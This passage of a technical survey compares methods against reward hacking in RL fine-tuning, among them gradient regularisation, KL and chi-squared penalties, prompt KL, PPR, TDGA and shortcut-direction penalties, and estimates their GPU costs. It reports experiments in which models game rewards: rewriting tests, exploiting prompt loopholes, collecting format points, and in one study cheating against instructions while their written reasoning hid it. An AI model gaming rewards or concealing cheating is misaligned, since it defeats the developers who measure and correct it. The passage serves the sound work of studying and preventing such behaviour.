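Rule-based rewards are harder to exploit, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy can still game them by collecting the easiest points. On GSM8K, a correct answer earned up to 2 points, and formatting, such as giving an integer and using the required tags, earned up to 3. A wrong answer in perfect format could therefore earn 3 of the 5 points.

Without regularisation, the policy soon concentrated on format. Gradient regularisation gave slightly worse formatting but higher accuracy, 50.9% against 46.7% for the 0.5B policy and 75.7% against 72.9% for the 1.5B policy. Ackermann and colleagues call the concentration on format a kind of reward hacking, although the policy does exactly what each part of the reward is meant to encourage. The developer's weighting of the reward is as much the cause as the policy, and the obvious first remedy would be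 to give fewer points for format.

They make a similar argument about MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 46.3% of the test problems before training, 54.8% after GRPO and 57.6% after GRPO with GR. They did not test a KL penalty on this dataset. To find the source of the difference, they grouped the questions by how often the starting model solved questions of the same topic and difficulty level. The table gives percent accuracy at steps 250 and 1,000.

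| Accuracy of the starting model on the group | No regularisation | GR |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15.2 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 39.0 → 37.6 | 39.8 → 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 57.7 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 76.2 → 73.9 | 75.7 → 76.5 |
| Above 80% | 87.0 → 87.9 | 87.9 → 89.2 |

Without gradient regularisation, the policy kept improving after step 250 only on the easiest questions and got worse on all the others. With regularisation, it improved on every group of questions. Ackermann and colleagues count neglecting hard questions as reward hacking because a policy can raise its average reward by perfecting the easy ones, while the developer wants a model that can solve them all.

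That reading is hard to accept because most of the reward on MATH is for correct answers. A policy that loses accuracy on four of the five groups therefore also loses reward, unless it does better on the training questions than on the test questions. Hacking should raise the proxy reward, but this looks more like overfitting or unstable training. The largest fall, 2.3 points, was also on the second-easiest group. The result is better evidence that GR stabilises training than that it reduces hacking, but it is only modest evidence of stabilisation because the changes were one or two points in a single pair of runs.

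### Smoothing the reward instead of the policy

If sharp peaks in the proxy cause reward hacking, flattening the proxy itself should also help. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* tests this on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. A second network, the reward model, scores the image for a given text prompt, and training passes the gradient of that score back through the image into the diffusion model. The diffusion model therefore learns the pixel changes that raise the score fastest, much as an attacker finds changes that fool a classifier.

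The researchers approximated the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of a picture x in one step:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖).

For example, a picture that scores 10 but whose neighbours score 2 now counts as a 2, so it loses to a picture that scores 6 and whose neighbours score 5. The reward model stays unchanged. A second version applies SAM to the generator's weights instead.

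They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, on the unmodified reward and measured the reward's sharpness during training. Greater sharpness correlated with lower scores from two reward models not used in training, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). As in the summarisation run, sharpness and scores may both simply have drifted as training continued.

The next table shows the effect of adding each kind of smoothing to four existing ways of fine-tuning this model. Each cell gives the PickScore, then the ImageReward score. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 20.55 and −0.069.

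| Fine-tuning method | No smoothing | Picture only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 20.67 / 0.126 | 20.82 / 0.182 | 20.78 / 0.157 | 20.91 / 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 20.35 / 0.032 | 21.22 / 0.453 | 21.43 / 0.511 | 21.53 / 0.528 |
| ReFL | 21.96 / 0.794 | 22.01 / 0.868 | 22.01 / 0.882 | 22.13 / 0.932 |
| DRTune | 21.91 / 0.842 | 21.83 / 0.878 | 21.83 / 0.853 | 21.92 / 0.903 |

Using both kinds together gave the best scores with every method. Neither kind was clearly better alone, since each scored higher on ImageReward with two of the four methods. With DRTune, each kind alone slightly lowered the PickScore, which contradicts the claim in *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* that each consistently improves every score.

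Only AlignProp showed signs of hacking on these prompts, because its PickScore fell below the original model's while its training reward rose. Smoothing reversed the fall, but it also raised the training reward from 25.12 to 32.02. Blocking exploits alone should not raise the score being exploited, so much of the gain must come from better optimisation. The rule-based maths results with GR showed the same pattern.

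Gains were smaller on newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune without smoothing lowered the PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33, and smoothing raised it to 22.41. ImageReward rose from 1.162 to 1.212.

Smoothing improved the scores with both ReFL and DRTune, but not simply by keeping the generator near its starting point, as a KL penalty would. The researchers compared pictures from the original and fine-tuned generators using FID, a standard statistic that is higher when the pictures differ more. Smoothing reduced FID from 76.4 to 48.7 with ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune.

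Most of these scores come from reward models that may miss the same flaws as the training reward, so a small human study is a useful check. In *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models*, 17 people compared pictures from two newer generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, each fine-tuned with and without smoothing. They preferred the smoothed version's appearance in 57% to 65% of comparisons and its match to the prompt in 57% to 68%. Smoothing came out ahead in all eight averages, but the researchers consider the study too small to be conclusive.

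## Which other limits on training have been tested against reward hacking?

Ackermann and colleagues mainly compared GR with the KL penalty. Other researchers have also tried to replace or repair that penalty because of its effect on a policy that can earn the same reward honestly or by cheating.

### What the KL penalty leaves unchanged

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, starts from the best policy under a KL penalty of price β, which is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and compares the probabilities of two outputs:

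π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model for any β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states this as a known result and applies it to answer-checking programs that accept some wrong answers.

Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers to a question are honest and correct, 5% are hacks that the checker accepts, and the checker rejects the other 75%. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

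| Policy | Honest | Hacked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 28.4% | 7.1% | 64.5% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 56.9% | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

The honest answer is four times as likely as the hack in every row, so a stronger penalty reduces hacking only by reducing honest answers in the same proportion.

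The penalty coefficient β does matter when the hack earns more reward than the honest answer. If the checker gives the hack a reward of 1.2, the exponential term multiplies the hack's odds relative to the honest answer by 7.4 at β = 0.1, making the hack 1.8 times as probable. At β = 0.5 it multiplies them by only 1.5, and the honest answer is still 2.7 times as probable as the hack. The KL penalty therefore gives some protection against hacks that the proxy rewards more than honest work, but none against hacks that it rewards equally.

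Real training may never reach this optimum. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Hacks started at 12.8% of accepted answers, and the formula predicts that this share should stay fixed. The share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, it averaged 16.0% across ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO in that same setting, the share rose by about 66 percentage points.

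The dependence arises because all the problems update the same weights. Training on a problem whose checker accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more probable on every problem, and training on one whose checker rejects it makes it less probable on every problem. The dependence disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network. In the runs where each problem had its own wrong answer, adding a KL penalty with β = 0.3 brought the share of hacks back to its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had preserved the reference model's faults. The setting is very artificial, with planted hacks and only two-digit answers, but it shows that the penalty can do harm.

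A KL penalty can also make cheating harder to spot. Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI (2026) trained two open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Olmo 32B, on coding problems that the models could almost never solve. The system prompt described the weaknesses in the tests and asked the model not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them with and without the penalty. With it, the reasoning a model wrote before its answer matched its behaviour less often. The mismatch rate rose from about 70% to nearly 100% in Qwen, and it also rose in three runs of Olmo.

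The researchers' preferred explanation is that the cheating needed no written reasoning, so the reward did not favour reasoning that described it, while the penalty pulled the text back towards the reference model's honest-looking attempts. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of mismatches. The researchers call the work preliminary, and the same three hacks worked on every problem.

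### A different measure of distance

Laidlaw and colleagues also keep the policy near a reference, but they measure the distance differently. Their objective is

J(π, r) − λ · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ₀),

where J(π, r) is the policy's expected return under the proxy reward r. The *occupancy measure* μ_π is the share of time that the policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted, and μ₀ is the same for the reference policy. The χ² divergence is

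χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)² / Q(y) − 1.

The squared term makes the χ² divergence much larger than the KL divergence for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. Suppose training raises the probability of a hack to 10%. If the probability was 0.01% in the reference policy, the hack adds 0.69 to the KL divergence and 100 to the χ² divergence. If it was 0.0001%, the hack adds 1.15 to the KL divergence and 10,000 to the χ² divergence.

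Occupancy matters when a policy acts many times in a row. In one simulation, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy captures the change in glucose.

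The theory also supplies a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and measure every gain in standard deviations of the relevant reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

With ρ = 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence (χ²) of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or 0.33. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the bound is −1, which doesn't rule out hacking. No policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ², so at this ρ the bound rules out a loss only when a policy achieves at least 80% of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence.

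The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The KL column shows results with the usual penalty on action probabilities, and the χ² column shows results with the new penalty on occupancy.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL | χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
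| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Training without a penalty made the true reward worse than the reference policy's on every task, which is reward hacking by the paper's definition. The new χ² penalty clearly beat the usual KL penalty on insulin dosing and on the grid task. On the chat model the difference was 0.13, and the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs, so the case for χ² in language models rests more on its smaller standard deviation (0.07) than on its average. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen by the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy can't measure.

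For a model that gives one response to one prompt, occupancy and action probabilities are the same, but the researchers expect the distinction to matter for language models once training covers long conversations and tool use. Occupancy also takes more work to penalise. No formula gives it directly, so they train a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and use its output to estimate the divergence.

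Changing the divergence doesn't help against a hack that earns the same reward as an honest answer. In the single-response case, the χ² penalty also depends only on the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), so responses with equal reward have equal ratios at the optimum. The honest answer in the earlier example would therefore still be four times as probable as the hack.

Training often limits both how far each update moves the policy from its current version and how far the policy moves from a reference policy, and these limits can conflict. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues balance the two in a single objective and report better alignment than standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.

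### Limiting changes to how the model reads the prompt

The argument about equal rewards assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each prompt independently. A real network computes all these probabilities from shared weights, so a limit that doesn't depend on the response can still change which responses the policy learns.

*Prompt KL regularisation* relies on this. A language model predicts a next token at every position, including positions inside the prompt, where the next token is already known and ordinary reinforcement learning ignores the prediction. An ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, adds a charge for changing those predictions:

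β · Σₜ KL between π(·|x₁…xₜ) and π₀(·|x₁…xₜ),

with t running over the tokens of the prompt. The response has no such charge.

The model computes its prediction at each prompt token from that token's internal vectors, and it uses the same prompt's vectors, through attention, when it writes the response. If training starts to turn "write a function that passes these tests" into something closer to "make the tests pass by any means", and this changes the vectors, it will often change the predictions too, which the prompt KL penalty opposes. The constraint is indirect because the predictions are computed from only the last layer's vectors, so earlier layers can change as long as the predictions stay the same. Activation consistency training compares internal vectors directly, but on two versions of a prompt. Prompt KL compares two models on one prompt, so it does not constrain input sensitivity.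 If the reference model follows a user's mistaken opinion, the trained model can keep doing so.

The penalty kept the hack rate below 3% on three reward-hacking tasks of different sizes, while ordinary training reached rates of up to 100%. It did this without changing the reward or the environment, and accuracy on the true task was at least as good as with ordinary training. Since 100% is the worst case, the reduction may be smaller on the other tasks.

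Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its activations as it ran. Steering on the prompt tokens gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering on the response tokens. In the second, they moved prompt activations from one model into another, which could transfer hacking or reduce it. Both results suggest that much of the tendency to hack is present before the model writes its first word. They are weaker evidence that the penalty works by protecting those activations, since the penalty might also slow training in other ways. The explanation also seems a poor fit for hacks such as filling every answer with brackets, which don't depend on the model interpreting the prompt in a particular way.

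*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses a similar separation with a method called PPR. The policy trains on coding tasks with a task-specific prefix, such as a system prompt that casts the model as a programmer. The KL penalty applies to its full responses, but only under the default prefix, so the policy can still change in the context where it trains. Without any penalty, the hack rate under the programmer prefix reached 49.8%. A strong ordinary KL penalty suppressed hacking but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. PPR kept the accuracy gains from training and suppressed hacking even under the training prefix, where the penalty doesn't apply, so the effect must carry over through the shared weights. Inoculation prompting helped only partly and inconsistently.

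### Keeping weight updates in a trusted subspace

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, constrain the direction in which the weights move. They take the change in a weight matrix since the start of training, ΔW, and split it by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….

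Each v picks out a feature of the layer's input, the matching u is the direction the layer's output moves when that feature is present, and σ is the strength of that change. The first few terms usually account for much of the change in performance.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the leading output direction u₁ at step 20 and at step 80, where 1 means no rotation, in a clean run and in a run that learned to hack. The average over layers was about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where some layers fell below 0.1. This shows that u₁ rotated more in the hacking run, but not that the rotation causes hacking, because a policy that first learns to solve problems and then learns to cheat would change direction anyway.

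Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean, supervised data.
2. Decompose the resulting weight change and keep its top K output directions as the columns of a matrix U.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace the gradient G of each weight matrix with UΛUᵀG, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K).

For example, suppose K = 2 and the clean run gives singular values of 3 and 1, so u₁ and u₂ are weighted by 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient with components of 4 along each of u₁, u₂ and a third direction becomes 3, 1 and 0. The constraint is severe, since K = 1 leaves only 2,000 of the 4 million numbers in a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix free to change. Adam's rescaling of the steps could still move the model's weights partly out of the subspace.

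The projection restricts only the output side. Training can still use any input feature v, so the policy can become more sensitive to a cue in the prompt as long as its reaction stays within the trusted output directions. TDGA therefore does not, in general, limit input sensitivity or the size of the parameter gradient.

The test used Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The researchers measured true reward on 1,498 held-out examples, using prompts without the loophole. Every method also included a weak KL penalty.

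| Method | Best true reward | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| GR | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

In this independent test, GR delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. One likely reason is that an easily found loophole in the prompt may correspond to a flat optimum, which GR would not discourage. GR's effect also depends heavily on its strength, and Deng and colleagues report no search over strengths, so a better-tuned version might have delayed the collapse longer.

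TDGA's results are less complete than the table suggests. If the batch size counts rollouts, as it usually does, one pass through the data takes about 95 steps with 8 rollouts per prompt and 2,048 per update, so the last column falls at about step 190. The researchers describe the versions with K = 5 and K = 10 as free of hacking only until step 200, while the version with K = 1 had not reached the hacking level by step 400. A larger K allows more learning but also more hacking.

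TDGA also needs clean data, which developers often lack. A developer who has it could train on it for longer, or start ordinary reinforcement learning from the warmed-up weights. The paper doesn't compare TDGA with either option, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the projection. The researchers call the work a preliminary study.

### Penalising suspicious rollouts and tokens

Some methods lower the training signal for outputs that look like shortcuts. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built 80 pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. Using 60 of the pairs, they averaged the difference in the model's activations to get a "shortcut" direction. Each rollout then receives a score s for how far its activations point that way, and the reward becomes

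r − α · max(z, 0),

where z is the score's distance from the group average in standard deviations. The method needs no examples of the hack itself.

Wu and Tang let two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters rewrite the tests for LeetCode programming problems. The shortcut score separated hacking rollouts from others with an AUC of 97 (50 is chance), while control directions such as formality scored 51 to 57. They report that the penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the direction while the model generated text. They describe taking the score from the last token of the prompt, but all rollouts in a GRPO group share that token, so every z would be zero. The working version presumably uses a token from the response. A hack whose score is no higher than the group's average escapes the penalty, so training could favour hacks that the direction misses.

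The same experiments suggest that using easier problems is a simpler remedy for some hacks. The models first tried to cheat and failed, then attempted honest solutions, and went back to cheating when those earned too little reward. When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them honestly.

The blog post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes an earlier attempt to steer a policy away from sharp optima. At each position, the algorithm compares the reward the policy's most probable token would bring with that of a typical sampled token. If the advantage is unusually large, the update makes the most probable token less probable, on the theory that one word should rarely improve a piece of writing so much.

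The experiment compared 50 copies of GPT-2 small trained with this method and 50 trained without it. The reward was a sentiment score with a large bonus for the word "Nietzsche". The word appeared in 26% of outputs with the method and 85% without it, and the sentiment score excluding the bonus was about the same for both groups. The protection weakened over time because the reward rose into the hacking range near the end of training.

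The author also compared the reward surface around hacking and honest policies by moving the weights along the direction of greatest curvature. The curvature was similar close to each optimum, and only larger moves showed that the hacking policies were on much taller peaks. If this holds for larger models, a penalty that measures sharpness very close to the current weights could miss the difference.

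### Comparing the results

The hack rates in these experiments can't be ranked because they come from different models, rewards and kinds of cheating. This applies, for example, to the rate below 3% with prompt KL and the rate of 26% with the greedy-advantage method. Laidlaw and colleagues report true reward instead of a hack rate. The insulin and traffic results come from simulators, where a policy acts many times, and may not carry over to a model that writes one answer. Only comparisons within a study are fair, such as TDGA against GR and SAM, PPR against a KL penalty, or χ² against KL. No experiment described here compares prompt KL with GR or TDGA on the same task.

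| Method | What it constrains | What it needs | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Response probabilities, relative to a reference | Reference model | Most of the tasks below, as a baseline |
| χ² on occupancy | Time spent in each state and action, relative to a reference | Reference policy and a second network | Four simulators and a chat model |
| Prompt KL | Predictions on the prompt's tokens | Reference model | Three reward-hacking tasks |
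| PPR | Responses under a default prefix | Reference model and a pair of prefixes | Coding |
| TDGA | Output directions of weight updates | Clean supervised data | Maths problems with a loophole in the prompt |
| Shortcut score | Reward of rollouts with a high score | Paired sentences | Coding with editable tests |
| Greedy-advantage method | Tokens with unusually high advantage | No extra data | Sentiment with a bonus word |
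| GR, for comparison | Size of the parameter gradient | No extra data | Summaries, instructions, maths |

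## How do these penalties run on many GPUs, and what do they cost?

Some of these penalties add almost nothing to the cost of training, while others make it several times higher. The cost depends on how many extra passes through the network a penalty needs and how well it works with the methods developers use to split training across many GPUs.

### Spreading training over GPUs

In *data parallelism*, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and all make the same update. If a GPU's part doesn't fit in memory, the training code uses *gradient accumulation*. It splits that part into microbatches, runs a forward and a backward pass on each, adds up the gradients, and then updates the weights once.

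The largest policy that Ackermann and colleagues trained has 3 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, each GPU would need 12 GB for its copy of the weights, 12 GB for the gradient, and 24 GB for Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. That makes 48 GB before counting activations.

ZeRO, a method in the DeepSpeed training library, removes the duplicates by *sharding*, or dividing the numbers among the GPUs so that each stores only a part. Stage 1 shards Adam's averages, stage 2 also shards the gradient, and stage 3 also shards the weights. The PyTorch training library's counterpart to stage 3 is Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). When the weights are sharded, each GPU fetches a layer just before using it and discards it afterwards. The table shows the memory per GPU, in GB, for 3 billion weights on eight GPUs.

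| Scheme | Weights | Gradient | Adam's averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 27 |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 12 | 1.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

### Counting passes

A forward pass multiplies each layer's input by that layer's weights. A backward pass needs two such multiplications per layer, one for the derivative with respect to the layer's input and one for the derivative with respect to its weights. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of work, a backward pass takes 2 and an ordinary update takes 3. A backward pass that finds only the derivative with respect to the embeddings skips the weight derivatives and takes 1.

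The next table uses these units to estimate the work in one update. It leaves out communication between GPUs and the time to generate rollouts.

| Method | Passes per update | Work relative to no penalty | Extra storage as large as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 | None |
| KL penalty | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1.3 | Reference model |
| Jacobian penalty, double backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 input-only backward, 1 backward through both | 2 | None |
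| Jacobian penalty, finite difference | 2 forward, 2 backward | 2 | None |
| Lipschitz bound | 1 forward, 1 backward | Just over 1, for the matrix operations that cap the weights | None |
| Adversarial search with K steps | K + 2 forward, K input-only backward, 2 backward | 2 + 2K/3 | None |
| BCT | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1, plus one round of sampling before training | None |
| ACT, MLPCT, AttCT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1.3, or 1 with a cached clean pass | None with LoRA, otherwise a frozen copy or a cache |
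| GR | 2 forward, 2 backward | 2 | First gradient and unshifted weights |

### Double backpropagation and its obstacles

The random-projection version of the Jacobian penalty runs a forward pass, then a backward pass that computes vᵀJ at the embeddings for a random vector v. The training code has to record each operation in that backward pass, because the penalty |vᵀJ|² depends on the weights through it. A final backward pass goes through both recorded passes to compute the gradient for the weights. The first two passes take 2 units of compute and the final one takes 4, for a total of 6. Memory is often the tighter limit, because the GPU has to hold the activations and the intermediate results of the first backward pass at the same time.

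Second derivatives often fail in attention. A *fused kernel* computes the steps of attention in a single optimised GPU routine. PyTorch's attention tutorial lists two, FlashAttention and a memory-efficient kernel, alongside PyTorch's own implementation. A fused kernel has a separate routine for its backward pass, which PyTorch can differentiate only if someone has written a derivative for it. In the PyTorch forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user computing the Hessian of a GPT model got an error saying that FlashAttention had no such derivative. The thread *2nd derivative for attn is not working* reports the same failure with the memory-efficient kernel in PyTorch 2.1.0, for a model that had worked in 1.13.0. Later releases may behave differently, so developers should test the version they use.

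One user solved this by writing attention as a separate matrix multiplication and softmax. PyTorch can differentiate each of those operations twice, but this approach stores every attention weight. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, a layer with 32 heads has 537 million attention weights, which take up about 1 GB in 16-bit numbers. Attention consistency training needs no second derivative, but it has a similar problem because it compares attention weights, which fused kernels don't return.

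*Activation checkpointing* can also interfere with these penalties. It saves memory by discarding most activations in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. The older of PyTorch's two versions, called reentrant, stops with an error when code computes a derivative directly, as a Jacobian penalty does to get the derivative at the embeddings. According to PyTorch's documentation, the non-reentrant version supports this, and developers should choose a version explicitly.

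Non-reentrant checkpointing can repeat the forward computation without warning. According to PyTorch's *Replace non-reentrant checkpoint with a rewrite that can be nested*, it clears the recomputed activations as soon as the backward pass has read them, even if the code is set to keep them, so reading them again triggers another recomputation. A Jacobian penalty goes back through the layers twice, so it may trigger recomputation twice. That would raise its compute from 6 units to 8, still about twice the 4 units used by ordinary training with checkpointing.

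Sharded weights cause trouble for a related reason. Under ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP, a GPU discards a layer's weights after using them, but the final backward pass of a Jacobian penalty needs them again. The sharding software schedules its fetches for one forward pass followed by one backward pass, which doesn't fit a loss that itself contains a backward pass. Jukić and Šnajder used LoRA on their two largest models to stay within the memory of ordinary GPUs.

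### Avoiding the second derivative

A finite difference removes all of these obstacles. The developer adds a small amount of random noise, h·u, to the embeddings and penalises

‖f(x + hu) − f(x)‖² / h².

For small h, this is close to ‖Ju‖², whose average over random u is ‖J‖²_F, the same quantity that random projections of the output estimate. For the matrix J = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] from the earlier section, u = (1, 1) gives Ju = (3, 7) and ‖Ju‖² = 58, while u = (1, −1) gives Ju = (−1, −1) and ‖Ju‖² = 2. The average is 30, as before.

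The finite difference requires as much arithmetic as double backpropagation, but every pass is an ordinary forward or backward pass, so fused kernels, checkpointing and sharding all work.

If the developer wants to penalise the derivative of the loss instead, the trick resembles GR. Let g₁ be the parameter gradient at the original embeddings and g₂ the parameter gradient after moving the embeddings a distance h along the input gradient, multiplied by its length. To first order, minimising L + (λ/2)·‖∇ₓL‖² then uses the gradient

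(1 − λ/h) · g₁ + (λ/h) · g₂.

The code can multiply the two losses by these factors and accumulate their gradients in the same buffer, so it needs no second copy of the gradient. Each GPU shifts only the embeddings of its own examples, so the shift adds no communication between GPUs.

If h is too small, rounding hides the difference. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a logit near 10 can only change in steps of 0.0625, so a shift that should move it by 0.01 may not move it at all. If h is large, the penalty no longer measures a derivative, but the response to noise of that size may be closer to what the developer cares about. R3F, the consistency method mentioned in the section on adversarial training, adds noise to the inputs and reduces the divergence between the noisy and clean outputs.

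### The measured cost of JacHess

Jukić and Šnajder timed JacHess on Llama 2, averaging over ten runs. With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, training took 3.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. They normally used 1,000 unlabelled examples with training sets of up to 10,000, and estimate that this makes training about 1.22 times as long. The extra time is proportional to the number of unlabelled examples.

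That estimate fits only the larger tasks. RTE, one of the smallest, has about 2,500 training examples, so the same reasoning gives a factor of about 1.9. Scores rose sharply as the number of unlabelled examples increased from 500 to 1,000. Adding more raised them only marginally, although scores then varied less between runs.

The factor of 3.2 is surprisingly low for the published formula. Llama 2 has 32 layers, and sampling ten numbers from each gives 320 Hessian norms, each needing at least two backward passes. The code presumably combines or batches many of these passes. Jukić and Šnajder also compared JacHess with SAM but didn't report how long SAM took.

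### Gradient regularisation step by step

GR shifts the weights instead of the embeddings, which makes it harder to distribute. Ackermann and colleagues published this procedure for one update:

1. Generate the rollouts, score them, and save a copy of the weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the GRPO loss on each microbatch and add up the results.
3. If the norm of the total is above 10, scale it down to 10.
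4. Move the weights by ε times this gradient, with ε = 0.001. Shift only the transformer blocks, and leave the embeddings and the output layer alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at the shifted weights, with the same rollouts and rewards.
6. Subtract the first gradient from the second, multiply by γ/ε, and add the result to the first gradient.
7. Restore the saved weights and give the combined gradient to Adam, after DeepSpeed has clipped its norm to 1.

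Clipping can remove the penalty when the gradient is large and growing. If the two gradients point in the same direction and have norms of 12 and 15, clipping reduces both to 10, so their difference and the penalty become zero. The last clip also means that whenever the combined gradient's norm exceeds 1, the penalty can change the direction of the update but not the length of the gradient that Adam receives.

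A gradient of norm 10 spread evenly over 1.5 billion weights is about 0.00026 per weight, so multiplying it by ε shifts each weight by only about 0.00000026. A 32-bit number near 0.02 can represent a change that small, but bfloat16 values there are about 0.00012 apart. If the training code converts the weights to bfloat16 for each multiplication, as mixed-precision training does, most weights will be the same in both passes.

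### Why ZeRO stage 2 needs extra communication

Ackermann and colleagues trained with ZeRO stage 2. After the first round of backward passes, each of eight GPUs holds all the weights but only an eighth of the averaged gradient, so no GPU can shift the whole model on its own. The simplest solution is for each GPU to shift the weights that match its part of the gradient and send them to the others, just as it sends its new weights after every ordinary update. GR also averages a second gradient, so each update needs two rounds of gradient averaging and two of weight exchange, twice the usual traffic.

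Clipping adds one small exchange between GPUs. Each GPU computes the sum of squares of its part of the gradient, and the GPUs add these eight numbers to get the norm.

The published pseudocode saves the full weights and restores them before the update. For 3 billion weights on eight GPUs, the saved copy takes 12 GB and the first gradient 1.5 GB, which raises the total per GPU from 16.5 GB to 30 GB. Each GPU could instead save only the weights it updates. It would compute the update from their original values, and the usual exchange of updated weights between GPUs would then overwrite the rest of its shifted weights. This needs 3 GB of extra memory per GPU instead of 13.5 GB. GR also doesn't need the reference model used for a KL penalty, which takes 12 GB per GPU when stored unsharded in 32-bit.

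Under stage 3 or FSDP, each GPU shifts its own part of the weights in place, and the others receive the shifted values when they next fetch each layer. GR adds no separate exchange, but its second round of passes fetches every layer again. With LoRA, only the small adapter weights have gradients, so the saved copies and the traffic almost disappear, but GR still needs the same number of passes.

### A separate shift on each GPU

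SAM usually avoids the extra exchange by having each GPU compute its own gradient, shift its own copy of the weights, and compute a second gradient there. The GPUs average only the second gradients. Foret and colleagues trained this way when they introduced SAM.

Giving each GPU its own shift changes the penalty from the squared norm of the average gradient to the average of the squared norms. If two GPUs have gradients of 3 and −1 for a single weight, the square of their average is 1, but the average of their squares is 5. Separate shifts therefore also penalise differences between the gradients from different parts of the batch.

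Computing the penalty separately on each GPU would not fix the earlier example in which the user says A on one prompt and B on the other, the proxy rewards answer A on both, and the two gradients cancel. Putting the prompts on different GPUs makes the penalty nonzero, but each squared gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. The exact penalty would therefore push the weight on the user's opinion up from 3, making the policy more sensitive to its input.

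Giving each GPU its own shift also works poorly with sharding. Each GPU needs its own complete gradient, which takes up the 12 GB that stage 2 is designed to avoid storing. Under stage 3, the GPUs read each layer from a single shared set of weights, so they cannot all use different values.

### How much time GR adds

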